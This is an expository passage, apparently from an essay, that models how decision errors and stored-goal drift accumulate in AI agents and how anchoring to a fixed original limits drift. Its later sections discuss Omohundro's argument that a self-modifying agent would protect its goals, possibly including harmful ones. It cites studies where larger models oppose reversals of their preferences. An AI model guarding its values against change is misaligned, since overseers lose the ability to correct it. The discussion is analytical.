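An error that affects only the current action does not make the agent more likely to err later. An agent that decides wrongly 1% of the time will make about 10,000 wrong decisions in a million, but its next decision still has a 1% chance of being wrong.

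Errors in a stored goal do accumulate. Suppose an agent keeps a written record of how much weight to give to customers' interests, and rewrites it after every case. Each rewriting adds a small random error eₜ with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. If dₜ is the total drift after t cases, then:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + eₜ

The errors are independent, so their variances add. After t cases, the variance is ts² and the standard deviation is s√t. With s = 0.001, the standard deviation after a million cases is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. In the refund example, a change of one unit in the value of a refund would be enough to remove its advantage over a repair.

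Now suppose the agent compares the record with a fixed original after every case and corrects a fraction k of the difference:

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)dₜ + eₜ

The variance V settles where the correction removes as much as the new errors add:

V = (1 − k)²V + s², so V = s² / (2k − k²)

With k = 0.01, a correction of 1% per case, the standard deviation settles at about 0.007. After a million cases, this is about 140 times smaller than it would be without the correction.

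Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be corrected. If each decision has an independent probability r of causing an irreversible error, the probability of at least one such error in n decisions is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The table compares the four cases, with r set at one in a million.

| Type of error | After 1 decision | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of a single action | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
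| Spread of a stored goal | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spread of a stored goal with a 1% correction | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Chance of an irreversible error | 0.0001% | 1% | 63% |

To keep the chance of an irreversible error below 1% over a million decisions, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 100 million per decision. Stable values alone can't ensure that rate, because the damage remains even if the agent would never choose the same action again.

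The square-root rule assumes that the errors average to zero. If each rewriting also shifts the record by 0.0001 in the same direction, the record drifts by 100 after a million cases, far more than the random part. With the 1% correction, the accumulated shift settles at 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01. The correction works only if the original stays fixed. If the agent compares each version with the previous one, every small change looks acceptable and the drift continues.

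Running a language model doesn't normally change its weights, so an unlucky random choice in one conversation doesn't affect the values it starts the next one with. But an error can persist if the agent saves it in notes it reads later, or if developers train the model on its own output. Developers can limit drift by restarting the agent from the same weights and instructions, though this also discards anything useful it has learned.

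### Whether an agent would remove its own noise

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an advanced AI system able to change its own design would try to make its decisions more rational and protect its goals from change. This suggests that such an agent would remove the noise from its decisions, but it would benefit only where the errors set back its goals more than the effort of removing the noise would.

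The random utility model shows how much the errors cost. If the better of two options is ahead by d, the agent loses d whenever it picks the other one, so:

average loss per choice = d × Φ(−d / σ)

With σ = 1, the average loss is 0.046 for the choice between a refund and store credit, 0.16 for a refund and a repair, and 0.004 for a refund and ignoring the customer. The loss is greatest, at about 0.17, when d is 0.75, because errors on close calls do little harm and errors on obvious choices are rare. If a more careful calculation reduced the value of each choice by 0.05 units, it would be worth doing only for the choice between a refund and a repair. The agent would also need to estimate first, with little computation, how far apart the options are.

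Irreversible errors justify more care. If each decision carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing something worth a million units, the average loss is one unit per decision, so a check that prevents the loss is worth up to one unit each time. An agent would also have reason to keep some randomness, such as to stay unpredictable to an opponent or to make up for a lack of memory.

Protecting a stored goal takes much less computation than removing noise from every choice. An agent can compare its goal with a saved copy in a few operations, and almost any drift is a loss by its present values. An agent that could modify itself would therefore probably protect its goals long before it made all its actions consistent. It might then act noisily and still have very stable values, including any harmful ones it had when it started protecting them.

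An agent with several rankings, like the one Chawla and colleagues describe, could turn a temporary preference into a permanent one. If it drew one ranking at random while rewriting its own goals, it might keep that ranking and delete the others, and that single draw would then determine all its later choices.

The evidence on whether current models would protect their values is only indirect. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to such reversals, especially where the original preference was strong. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment worked no harder for outcomes they had consistently said they preferred, which is another reason for caution.
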